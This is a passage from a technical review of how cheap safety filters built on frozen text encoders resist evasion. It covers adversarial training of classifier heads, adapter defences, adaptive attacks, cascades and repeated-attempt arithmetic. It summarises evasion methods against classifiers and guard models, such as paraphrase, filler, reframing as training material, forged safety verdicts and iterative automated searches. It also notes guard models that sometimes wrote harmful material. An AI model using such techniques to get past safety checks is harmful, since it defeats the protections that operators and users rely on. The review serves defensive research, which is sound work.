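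Random deletion is also harder to use with a frozen encoder. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on fragments, whereas the builder of a lightweight filter can train only the head on the fragments' embeddings. The proof would still be valid, but if the encoder represents fragments poorly, the votes will be closer and the certificates will cover fewer edits. The frozen encoders that Tao and colleagues tested performed well with 10% of words missing, but a certificate for six edits requires deleting about 90%.

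## Adversarial training with a frozen encoder

Casadio and colleagues used adversarial training to make more boxes provable. An operator who doesn't need certificates can also use it to reduce successful evasions, but if the encoder is frozen, the training can change only the head.

### The worst shift for a linear head

Let y be +1 for a harmful text and −1 for a harmless one. Ordinary training of a logistic head picks the w and b that minimise the total of

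ln(1 + exp(−y(w·e + b)))

over the training texts. The margin term y(w·e + b) is positive when the head is right. Adversarial training lets an opponent shift each embedding by a vector δ of length up to ε, and minimises the loss under the worst shift:

min over w, b of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·(eᵢ + δᵢ) + b))).

Most networks need a search to find the inner maximum, but a linear head has an exact answer. The loss rises as the margin term falls, and the worst shift lowers that term by ε‖w‖, as in the proof for a ball. The objective is therefore

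min over w, b of Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·eᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖)).

In the running example, an ε of 0.2 raises the loss from 0.26 to 0.51.

The new term has the same effect as moving every training embedding a distance ε towards the boundary. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) contrasts this with the usual penalty on large weights, which rescales the loss. Both discourage large weights, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the adversarial penalty, unlike the usual one, fades once the head classifies a text confidently, because it is inside the logarithm.

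Many builders already get some of this protection unintentionally. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that training a support vector machine with its usual weight penalty is exactly equivalent to training one against worst-case shifts.

A builder with a few hundred examples gains little from adversarial training against shifts that can point in any direction. With 384 numbers per embedding, a flat boundary can almost always separate up to 385 texts, whatever their labels. When the training data can be separated this way, the most robust linear classifier is the one with the widest margin, according to *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021). Ordinary gradient descent approaches that same boundary if it runs long enough.

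The result differs if the opponent can change each number in the embedding by up to ε, because the penalty is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves that gradient descent on this objective generally converges to a different weight direction from ordinary training. In one example, two texts of the same class have embeddings (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), the boundary passes through the origin, and ε is 1/4. Ordinary training gives the first coordinate twice the weight of the second, while adversarial training gives the second no weight because the opponent can reduce that coordinate to 0 for the first text.

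They also show that training can be slow. For any ε and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which gradient descent is still well short of the minimum after that many steps. This matters little for a head with a few hundred weights, since each step takes little compute and the encoder has to process each text only once.

### When paraphrases move along the separating direction

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, with harmful texts at (0.3, 0.1) and harmless ones at (−0.3, −0.1). Paraphrasing can shift the first coordinate, which might reflect bluntness, by up to 0.4, and the second by up to 0.05. Ordinary training gives weights in the ratio 3 to 1, so a harmful text scores 3 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0. The worst paraphrase lowers the score by 3 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 1.25 and evades the classifier.

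Training against equal shifts in all directions keeps the 3-to-1 ratio, because the penalty ε‖w‖ doesn't depend on the directions in which paraphrases shift the embedding. A builder does better by measuring how far paraphrases shift each coordinate and training against a box of that shape. Training then puts all the weight on the second coordinate, and the worst-case paraphrase still scores 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the filter flags it.

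This only works because the second coordinate also separates the classes. If the classes differed only in the first, the worst-case margin term would be 0.3|w| − 0.4|w| = −0.1|w|. Any weight other than 0 would then increase the loss, so training would set w to 0 and the head would give every text the same score. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that adversarial training can underfit in this way when it perturbs only the input to a network's last layer. A more complex head would not help, because paraphrases of harmful and harmless texts could map to the same point.

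The distances measured earlier suggest that this is a practical problem. Replacing a word with a synonym moved the embeddings of short sentences by 0.59 on average. A filter could withstand every shift of that length only if each harmful training text were at least 1.18 away from each harmless one, which means a cosine similarity of 0.30 or less.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this limit in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*. An attack can raise a linear head's average loss by at most the product of a constant, the size of the head's weights, and the average distance the attack can move the representation. Training the head changes its weights but not that distance, which depends on the encoder. In one of their image experiments, a weight penalty cut the size of the weights from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss from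 0.74 to 0.46, while the encoder's sensitivity stayed at 0.98. Part of that improvement may not make the classifier harder to evade, since smaller weights alone don't move the decision boundary.

### A test on frozen text embeddings

In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) adversarially trained only the head of a text filter and then attacked the filter. It protects AI agents (chat models that use tools such as email and web search) by removing from their input any sentence that looks like an injected instruction. A frozen public encoder represents each sentence by its embedding and by how much the embedding of the whole text changes when the sentence is removed. The head is a neural network with two hidden layers and about 560,000 parameters, so the exact formula doesn't apply.

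The experiments used two sources of adversarial examples. One was a single gradient step within a box around each malicious sentence's representation, and the other was a set of paraphrases that a language model had written in advance in seven styles. For the attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each injection over six rounds, with feedback each time on whether it had worked against the protected agent. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack and the share of attacks that succeeded. The percentages in the first column are the weight of adversarial examples in training.

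| Filter | AgentDojo: tasks completed / attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks completed / attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% / 52.5% | 46.7% / 35.1% |
| Ordinary training | 57.6% / 8.0% | 36.7% / 8.6% |
| Embedding shifts, 1% | 49.4% / 4.2% | 24.7% / 6.9% |
| Paraphrases, 1% | 50.5% / 3.8% | 26.1% / 6.5% |
| Embedding shifts, 5% | 44.0% / 2.1% | 7.0% / 2.9% |
| Paraphrases, 5% | 41.7% / 0.0% | 3.3% / 1.6% |

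On AgentDojo, adversarial training stopped the remaining attacks but reduced the share of tasks completed by 16 percentage points. On AgentDyn, which has longer and more complex tasks, the classifier heads that stopped most attacks also left the agent almost unable to complete tasks.

The smaller differences on AgentDyn are unreliable. When Liu and colleagues raised the ordinary filter's threshold so that it deleted fewer sentences, the share of completed tasks should have stayed the same or risen, but it fell from 37% to 23%.

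The embedding shifts worked nearly as well as the paraphrases, even though most of the shifted points probably don't correspond to any text. The embedding gap therefore matters less for training than for certificates. A proof about points that no text can reach is worthless, but training on them can still improve the decision boundary.

### Four places to intervene

The head is only one of the places where a builder can add robustness.

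| What the builder changes | What stays cheap | What stops being frozen |
|---|---|---|
| The training examples | Everything, after encoding each new text once | Nothing |
| The head's training objective | Everything | Nothing |
| Small adapters inside the encoder | Running and storing the filter | The embeddings, though the original parameters stay fixed |
| The whole encoder | Running the filter, if the encoder is small | All the parameters and usually the embeddings |

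**More examples.** Encoding ten paraphrases of each of LionGuard 2's 26,207 training texts would take about 44 minutes at 10 milliseconds per paraphrase. *SafeGuider* (2025) takes this approach for an image generator, training a small classifier on the text encoder's embeddings of harmless and adversarial prompts. Training on random alterations can protect a classifier less than training on alterations chosen to fool it. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, a network trained on images with random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial images, compared with 18% for one trained on adversarial images.

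An adapter is a small trainable network inserted between the layers of a larger one. Training an adapter requires running every example through the encoder repeatedly. The operator must also host the encoder, which rules out encoders available only through a provider's service.

Fine-tuning the whole encoder can still produce a filter that takes little compute to run. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (Zheng, Rana and Stolcke, 2024) reports that a fine-tuned encoder with about 67 million parameters achieved accuracy comparable to a guard model with 7 billion, although the paper did not study evasion. But each policy may then need its own encoder, and any other heads that used the old embeddings need retraining. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* recommends making such retraining mandatory and warns against relying on confidence scores alone to detect that a head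 has stopped working.

Abad Rocamora and Schlarmann found a way to avoid this retraining. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained the text encoder of CLIP to give an altered text the embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered one:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over S′ near Sᵢ of ‖f_old(Sᵢ) − f_θ(S′)‖².

Here S′ differs from the text Sᵢ by one character, f_old is the original encoder, and f_θ is the new one. Existing heads should keep working because the embeddings of unaltered text barely change. The method looks for a bad edit by trying 50 positions, picking the worst, and then trying 50 characters there.

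On a news-topic task, adversarial training raised accuracy under a stronger one-character attack from 44.7% to 60.1%, while accuracy on unaltered text fell only from 74.4% to 73.9%. Training on a single random edit per text gave about half the improvement, so random examples helped more here than in the digit experiments. The experiments did not include word substitutions.

Adversarial training can also protect encoders against word substitutions. In *RobustSentEmbed*, Rafiei Asl, Panzade and colleagues (2024) trained a sentence encoder on worst-case shifts of its token vectors and sentence embeddings. Across seven tasks, TextFooler's average success rate was 37% against this encoder and 73% against a standard one. The success rates of four similar attacks also fell by about half or more. The researchers fine-tuned the encoders for each task, so these figures don't show how well the encoder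 would resist attacks if frozen.

Builders can freeze an encoder that someone else has already made robust. Nern and colleagues started with an image encoder that had undergone adversarial training. When they trained only a linear head on top of it, the model classified 42.2% of attacked images correctly on a new task. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model reduced this to 3.9%, but raised accuracy on unaltered images from 70.9% to 94.2%. With a different robust encoder, whose training images were much less like those of the new task, fine-tuning gave higher accuracy than the linear head alone on both attacked and unaltered images. Freezing therefore preserves robustness only if the encoder is robust on the kind of data that the filter will receive.

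### Gamma-Guard

The most striking results for adapters come from guard models with 8 billion parameters, not from lightweight filters. Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, added trainable parts to Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 and left the original parameters unchanged. The main adapter comes directly after the layer that turns tokens into vectors. It replaces each vector x with

x + γΔ(x),

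where Δ is a small network that compresses 4,096 numbers to 512 and expands them again. The multiplier γ starts at about zero, so the guard initially behaves as before. The adapter's output also corrects the attention weights in every fifth layer, which are meant to focus on the words that matter. A further filter smooths out rapid changes between neighbouring tokens in the first few layers.

Lv and colleagues report that these parts add less than 0.1% to the parameter count and about 2% to the running time. Accuracy across five attacks averaged 66% with the main adapter alone and 97% when every fifth layer also had an attention correction.

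They trained the added parts on 300 original and 300 attacked texts from the same three benchmarks they used for testing. The training moves the modified guard's verdict closer to the original guard's. This makes sense only if the original guard is given the unaltered text, since otherwise the adapters would learn to copy its mistakes on attacked text. The paper does not specify which version the original guard is given.

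The test covered twelve attacks: two that add text, seven that substitute words and three that rewrite sentences. These are the average accuracies under attack, calculated from the results for each attack on 100 examples per benchmark:

| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3: before / after | Llama Guard 2: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2.8% / 94.2% | 5.2% / 95.1% |
| XSTest | 2.0% / 92.3% | 14.8% / 84.4% |
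| AdvBench | 22.2% / 86.8% | 1.0% / 77.8% |

The headline claim of a rise from at most 5% to about 95% holds for BeaverTails but overstates the gains on the other two benchmarks. Sentence rewriting was the hardest attack to stop, with accuracy as low as 66% for Llama Guard 3 on AdvBench.

On unaltered texts, Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell from 100% to 92%. The starting score was perfect partly because the researchers trusted a label only when Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a human check all agreed. The test texts were therefore clear cases, and the loss could be larger on ordinary traffic. Lv and colleagues do not separate missed harmful texts from false alarms, so it is unclear how much of the robustness comes from flagging more texts.

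Nothing in the test suggests that the attackers knew about the adapters. Lv and colleagues followed the published description of each attack and report no version designed to evade Gamma-Guard. On BeaverTails, nine of the twelve attacks reduced the original Llama Guard 3 to exactly 0%, as we would expect if the test contained only texts that had already evaded it. In that case, Gamma-Guard was tested on texts written to evade a different classifier.

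### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Training against one attack can make another easier. In the two-coordinate example, the retrained head withstands every paraphrase that moves texts as expected, but its margin against shifts in any direction is 0.10, compared with 0.32 for the original head. An attacker who finds an edit that lowers the second coordinate, perhaps by adding filler, can now evade the head with a smaller shift. A test that reused the old paraphrases would show the improvement but miss the smaller margin.

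Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in practice when they attacked twelve published defences for chat models. One defence trained on known attacks had let through 2% of injections on a fixed test set, but a search aimed at that defence succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise. Searching for new attacks throughout training can produce robustness, but only against the kinds of change the search covers. Granite Guardian's failures on a reworded jailbreak template fit this explanation.

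The four stand-alone detectors they tested are closer to lightweight filters, although the three with public designs are fine-tuned models about the size of BERT. The attacker saw each detector's score and used a language model to propose changes, keeping those that worked best. The attack succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and more than 90% of the time against each of the others.

The attacker's effort greatly affects the success rate. Liu and colleagues also tested PIGuard, and their six-round attack succeeded only 27% of the time. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because they used different chat models and Liu and colleagues' attacker saw whether an injection worked but not the detector's score. Still, the gap suggests that a more determined attacker would also beat Liu and colleagues' own filter more often than the 8% in the table.

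In an adaptive test, the attacker has to know how the defence works and search for evasions against the defended classifier, with enough attempts that more would make little difference. For a filter with a public encoder, this means attacking the retrained head with paraphrase, filler, misspellings and computed changes, including kinds of edit left out of its training. The tester should also report the false positive rate at the threshold used in the test.

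People should also act as attackers and judges. In a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. The researchers also checked successful attacks by hand, because the models that usually judge such tests can be fooled too.

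## Whether low cost means low robustness

Adversarial training of the head costs little, but it can't make a frozen encoder less sensitive to edits. An operator might conclude that only a bigger model can provide robustness. Whether that is right depends on what makes the filter cheap, and there are four possibilities:

- The encoder is small, with tens of millions of parameters instead of billions.
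- The encoder is frozen, so nobody pays to fine-tune it and several filters can share its embeddings.
- The head is simple.
- The filter gives its verdict at once, without first writing out its reasoning.

A lightweight filter usually has all four properties. Guard models are large and fine-tuned, and some also write out their reasoning. If a guard model withstands an attack better than a lightweight filter, the comparison alone doesn't show which property caused the difference.

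### Size and freezing

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models of the same design but different sizes, from 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters, as classifiers. They then attacked each one by using a gradient search to choose ten tokens to append to the text. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

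Larger models may also be more robust mainly against the attacks that need the most compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that increasing the size of chat models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters protected them well against the same kind of gradient search, but hardly at all against a jailbreak method that needs little compute.

Larger models gained more from adversarial training. Howe and colleagues trained models against adversarial tokens at the end of a text, then tested them with the tokens placed 90% of the way through. The large models kept most of their protection, while the small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably withstood tokens at the start. This training changed all the parameters, so a filter with a frozen encoder can't benefit in the same way.

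There is a stronger case that freezing the encoder reduces robustness, because only changing the encoder can make it less sensitive to edits. But the loss is smaller if the builder starts with an encoder that is already robust.

### The head

Simple heads have a better record than their reputation suggests, with one exception that Google found when it built misuse detectors for its chat model Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks by reading Gemini's activations instead of text embeddings. Gemini computes those activations anyway, so running such a classifier costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to classify the request.

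The table compares three of these classifiers with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was instructed to judge each prompt. The selected classifier, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests, is a small neural network that finds the most suspicious stretch of ten tokens.

| Classifier | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
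|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 70.5% | 47.6% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, peak of a moving average | 3.0% | 14.2% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Selected classifier | 2.4% | 42.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 20.7% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The two linear classifiers are trained in the same way, and each flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts. One averages the scores of all the tokens, and the other takes the highest value of a moving average. Taking the highest value cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 70% to 3%, so the main weakness was the averaging, not the linear head. But it also raised the false alarm rate on harmless multi-turn conversations about security from 8% to 75%. Kramár and colleagues add that their training setup suited larger classifiers, which may have held back both linear ones.

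Most text encoders average or otherwise combine the token vectors before passing the result to the classifier head. A lightweight filter can therefore benefit from a peak score only if its builder splits the text into windows and scores each one separately.

The rewritten attacks come closest to evasion as defined here. Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each harmful request in a story, and another model checked that the answer to the story was still harmful. The selected classifier missed 42% of these prompts, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although both missed 8.6% of plain short attacks. On the rewritten attacks, the classifier's low cost clearly came with lower robustness, but it did better than Flash on known jailbreaks.

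Kramár and colleagues report a weighted error of 2.6% for the selected classifier and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a low overall score can hide missed attacks. They also say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

### Written reasoning

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained two versions of a 1.24-billion-parameter language model on the same 127,465 examples. The version trained to write out its reasoning before its verdict had an average F1 score of 81.35, and the version trained to give only the verdict scored 81.42. When Na had a reasoning guard regenerate its reasoning several times, the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5% of inputs.

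Na also trained LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters and linear heads. It scored 82.90, compared with 82.05 for GuardReasoner-1B, a published guard that writes out its reasoning. At a threshold strict enough that each flagged only 1% of harmless texts, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard's scores bunched near 0 and 1, so they ranked the texts too coarsely for such a strict threshold.

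Na fine-tuned all of LeanGuard's parameters, so it isn't a frozen-encoder filter. Na calls it robust in the sense that it tolerates mistakes in the training labels. It still scored 80.6 after Na corrupted 30% of them. The study didn't test evasion, so while its accuracy results support leaving out written reasoning, they don't show whether reasoning would help against disguised text.

Na puts the saving in computation at about a hundredfold, assuming that the reasoning model reprocesses the whole input for every token it writes. Models normally store and reuse their earlier results, so the saving in computation is much smaller. The saving in time is more certain because a model has to write its tokens one after another.

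### HoloAegis against larger guard models

HoloAegis, the filter that Li and colleagues built from a frozen encoder and up to 300 averages per class, is lightweight in all four ways. It takes 10.6 milliseconds per text on a modest graphics card, nearly all of it spent running the encoder. When it processes 100 texts together, the time falls to 0.44 milliseconds per text.

The second version of the paper, from September 2026, is the one to use. It retracts a theoretical bound, replaces a table whose numbers had no traceable records, and drops comparisons with rivals that had been tested on different data. Li and colleagues instead ran two guard models on the same test prompts as HoloAegis. These are the AUCs:

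| Test set | HoloAegis | ShieldGemma, 2B | WildGuard, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (toxic messages to a chatbot) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| XSTest (harmless requests that sound dangerous, and harmful ones) | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Nobody altered these prompts to evade a filter, so the table compares accuracy when no one is attacking. The comparison also favours HoloAegis, because Li and colleagues computed its averages from labelled examples in each benchmark, while the guard models ran with their standard instructions. The paper's claim that HoloAegis needs 1/4000 of WildGuard's memory leaves out the encoder, which has 33 million parameters at four bytes each and takes about 130 megabytes. Including it makes the ratio about 1 to 100.

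HoloAegis did only a little better than guessing on XSTest, which is a reason to worry about evasion. XSTest puts alarming words into harmless questions. An evader does the reverse, but a filter needs to separate meaning from wording in both cases. Using more averages per class in the head didn't help; the AUC on XSTest was 0.73 with 30 instead of 300. A much larger frozen encoder raised the AUC on ToxicChat only from 0.957 to 0.961, but Li and colleagues didn't report that comparison for XSTest, where a better encoder might matter more.

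Their only test with altered text was the leetspeak one, and they didn't run the guard models on it.

### The same attacks on different judges

In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly by sending the same attacks to eight systems. The fastest is Jev, a TypeSafe AI product that answers preset questions with probabilities and writes no text. It isn't an embedding filter, but it is also marketed as cheap and fast. The others include two GPT models and three GLM models prompted to act as judges.

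Each figure for moderation comes from 100 harmful or 100 harmless requests, and the phishing figures come from 100 phishing emails.

| Measure | Jev | GPT judges | GLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per verdict | 0.7 s | 3.9–4.6 s | 8.7–23.9 s |
| Harmless requests flagged | 27% | 15–17% | 9–12% |
| Blocked requests that passed after a reframing | 9% | 54–56% | 15–28% |
| Phishing caught without an attack | 62% | 61–64% | 77–81% |
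| Flagged phishing that passed with forged safety verdicts added | 29% | 28–33% | 8–11% |

On moderation, Jev, the fast judge, withstood the strongest attack at least as well as the slow judges, but its robustness came with false alarms. On phishing, it was about as weak against forged verdicts as the GPT judges and clearly weaker than the GLM judges, although forged verdicts of the same kind had never worked against it on moderation. The researchers suggest that Jev does well when a text breaks a clear rule, while recognising phishing requires weighing an email's sender, links and tone together.

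The 54–56% figure needs careful interpretation because the reframing asked only for a general explanation of why people do such things, so a judge may have been right to pass it. The study didn't check how a chatbot would have answered.

The attack with the highest success rate was against a guard model, Llama Guard 3. Adding one sentence that presented the email as training material made it miss 62% of the phishing it had flagged. The same sentence had no effect on Jev, and a similar one made Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller classifier, flag more prompt injections than before. The effect seems to depend more on what each classifier learned to detect than on its size or price.

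### Prompts the guards had probably not seen

Part of a large guard model's lead may come from exposure to public test prompts during training. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best of them overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

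Part of the drop that Young reports for other guards comes from the mix of prompts. The public set contained 500 harmless prompts and the new set only 10, so a guard that passes nearly everything will look worse on the new set even if its detection is unchanged. Young's totals are enough to calculate the share of harmful prompts that each guard caught. The ranges reflect uncertainty about the 10 harmless prompts in the new set.

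| Guard model | Accuracy: public / new | Harmful prompts caught: public / new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% / 33.8% | 90–91% / 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% / 41.5% | 84–85% / 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 84.8% / 46.9% | 82–83% / 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2% / 49.7% | 49–51% / 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% / 24.8% | 21–22% / 19–27% |

The three strongest guards caught a much smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new set than in the public one, while Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth in both. The smaller versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 had higher overall accuracy than the larger ones, though the small Llama Guard wrongly flagged far more harmless prompts than the large one.

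The new prompts put requests into a business or research setting, and some are hard to classify. In one of Young's examples, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into a company's vendor database. A filter can't verify that claim from the text alone. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

Young found that two of the guards answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11% to 14% of their responses, and sometimes wrote the harmful material themselves. A lightweight filter can't fail this way because its logistic head can only return a number.

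### What a cascade leaves unexamined

An operator doesn't have to choose between a cheap filter and an expensive judge. In a cascade, the cheap filter examines everything and sends only some texts to the judge. Suppose the filter costs 1 unit per text, the judge costs 100, and the filter sends on 5% of the traffic. The average cost per text is

1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6,

compared with 100 for the judge alone and 101 for running both on everything.

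A cascade saves computation by sending the judge only the texts that the filter flags, so an attacker tries to get past the filter. If disguised harmful texts get past the filter 40% of the time and past the judge 10% of the time, and the two make mistakes independently, the cascade stops 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of these texts, while the judge alone would stop 90%. Running both on every text and blocking whatever either one flags would stop 96%, but it would also add the filter's false alarms to the judge's. GuardrailAgent instead uses its language model to examine the texts that its similarity filter passes, and the model stopped most of the paraphrased prompts that got past the filter.

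*When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) compares cascades of language models to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. It also describes an attack that raises the cost of running a cascade. The attacker makes harmless traffic look suspicious, so that it gets sent to the expensive judge. In the example, traffic that always reaches the judge costs 101 units per text instead of 6.

#### Which texts go to the judge

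Many cascades send on only uncertain cases, meaning texts that score near the filter's threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a filter with a threshold of 0.15 and a margin of 0.05, which sends on texts scoring from 0.10 to 0.20. A margin of 0.15 would widen that range to 0 to 0.30 and require far more computation.

Successful evasions can score well below a narrow band. Ahmed and colleagues report that most of the 60 disguised prompts that their boosted-tree head missed had scores of about 0.02. The cascade with the narrow band would pass those prompts as confidently harmless. (Scores that low also conflict with their report that a threshold of 0.03 caught all 60.)

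Li and colleagues tried a band of this kind with HoloAegis and WildGuard:

| Test set | HoloAegis alone | WildGuard alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.975 |
| XSTest | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| HarmBench | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

On XSTest, the cascade fixed most of the weakness but sent 96% of the prompts to WildGuard, so it saved almost nothing. On HarmBench, it made the results worse. HoloAegis ranked the texts in the uncertain band better than WildGuard did there (an AUC of 0.98 versus 0.88). A score near the threshold shows that the filter's classification is uncertain, but WildGuard's may be no more accurate. Li and colleagues recommend measuring which of the two is stronger on each kind of content and routing accordingly.

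A judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the filter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast judges, reports cascades that gained at most 2.7 points of accuracy over the better of their two judges, even with the best possible thresholds. In one cascade, the fast judge performed so close to chance that at least 92% of the items had to go to the second judge. Hard traffic also reduces the computation a cascade saves. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs an encoder of 147 million parameters with a guard model of 8 billion. On a multilingual test, the pair reached an F1 of 77.4% on prompts when the encoder sent 43% of them to the guard model, and 81.1% when it sent 62%.

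#### Cascades in use

The best results come from cascades whose first stage reads the chat model's own activations. Kramár and colleagues combined their selected classifier with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the pair had a lower weighted error than either alone when the classifier passed 8% of prompts to Gemini. They also report outperforming Gemini 2.5 Flash at about 1/50 of its cost. The two figures probably describe different settings, since passing on 8% of prompts of equal length would cost about 1/12 as much as having Gemini judge them all. The error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings they compared.

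Anthropic's cascade for Claude, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, passes about 5.5% of exchanges to its next stage. The final score for those exchanges weights the linear head at 55% and a fine-tuned classifier at 45%. Their mistakes are more independent of each other than those of two fine-tuned classifiers. The system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run one large classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic.

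Paid attackers found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. That rate, 0.005 per thousand attempts, is the lowest among the four systems Anthropic compared. But a single success is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the 0.019 measured for the oldest system. The results therefore show that a very robust system can include a first stage that uses little compute, but they are not enough to rank the four systems.

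These results don't carry over directly to a frozen text encoder. A chat model has to interpret a disguised request before it can answer it, and its activations may then represent the request's meaning. A small separate encoder may never interpret the text correctly, as happened with the Base64 prompts.

### A hundred attempts

If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

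1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87.

If an attacker gets 100 attempts, halving the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 1% still leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Keeping that total at 5% would require a chance per attempt of about 0.05%. Allowing only ten attempts at 2% each lowers the total to 18%. To get the same total with 100 attempts allowed, the operator would need a filter about ten times as robust.

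Real attempts are not independent, and this can help either side. If 2% of requests pass in almost any wording and the others never do, retrying helps the attacker little. An attacker who learns from each failure succeeds more often than the formula predicts. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, the success rate rose smoothly as the attacker used more computing power. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker gained at every model size tested, though by less for larger models.

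A fast filter also lets an attacker make more attempts in the same time. Li, Huang and colleagues ran the same automated search, with up to eight queries for each of 50 requests, against Jev and GPT-6 Astra. The search took about 200 seconds and cost five cents against Jev, and took about 1,600 seconds against GPT-6 Astra. It succeeded on 5 requests against Jev and 11 against GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the phrases it tried came from attacks on language-model judges, so the comparison favoured Jev. An attacker with a copy of a filter that takes 10 milliseconds per text could make 100 attempts per second without the operator seeing any of them.

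Expensive judges can give different decisions on the same text, so an attacker may get a blocked request through by sending it again. When the researchers resubmitted unaltered requests, the GPT and GLM judges changed their decisions 5% to 9% of the time, compared with 1% for Jev. A lightweight filter with a frozen encoder and a fixed head gives the same text the same score every time, so the attacker has to change the text.

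### Retraining, full coverage and account limits

Defenders of cheap filters can reply that filters shouldn't be compared on a single verdict, because a cheap filter can be retrained within minutes, can examine every message, and leaves money for other protections.

Retraining is quick. Li and colleagues update HoloAegis by recomputing its averages, without gradient training. Na's encoder reached an F1 of 81.4 with a quarter of the training data, only 1.5 points below its score with the full set. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and small models needed less computing power than large ones to become equally robust. These last two results come from training whole models, though. A new head on a frozen encoder can use only the differences that the encoder preserves.

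Quick retraining also depends on someone noticing the evasion. A text that the filter wrongly passes looks like any other passed text in the logs, so the operator has to learn about it from user reports, audits or a second classifier. Another option is to check passed texts at random. If the judge in the cost example also examines a random 1% of the texts that the filter passes, the average cost rises from 6 units to about 7. The chance that the judge examines at least one of an attacker's messages grows with each message that gets past the filter, and reaches 63% after 100.

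Checking every message matters most when the alternative is to check only a sample. A judge that catches 95% of harmful texts but checks only a tenth of the traffic stops 9.5% of them, while a filter that catches 60% and checks all the traffic stops 60%. The compute saved by using a filter can also go toward scoring windows separately or running a second encoder, although smoothing with 1,000 encodings per message would use it up.

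Account limits restrict repeated attempts, and Kramár and colleagues mention user-level measures as a complement to their classifiers. Suppose an operator suspends an account after five blocked messages. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding before the suspension. With twenty accounts, the chance rises to 87%, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

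Such a limit also requires a low false positive rate. Someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day through a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of them will reach five blocks in about 25 days. At the 0.05% rate that Anthropic reports, it would take about 500 days. An operator with a less accurate filter would have to let old blocks expire or have a person review each suspension, and that review may cost more than the filter.
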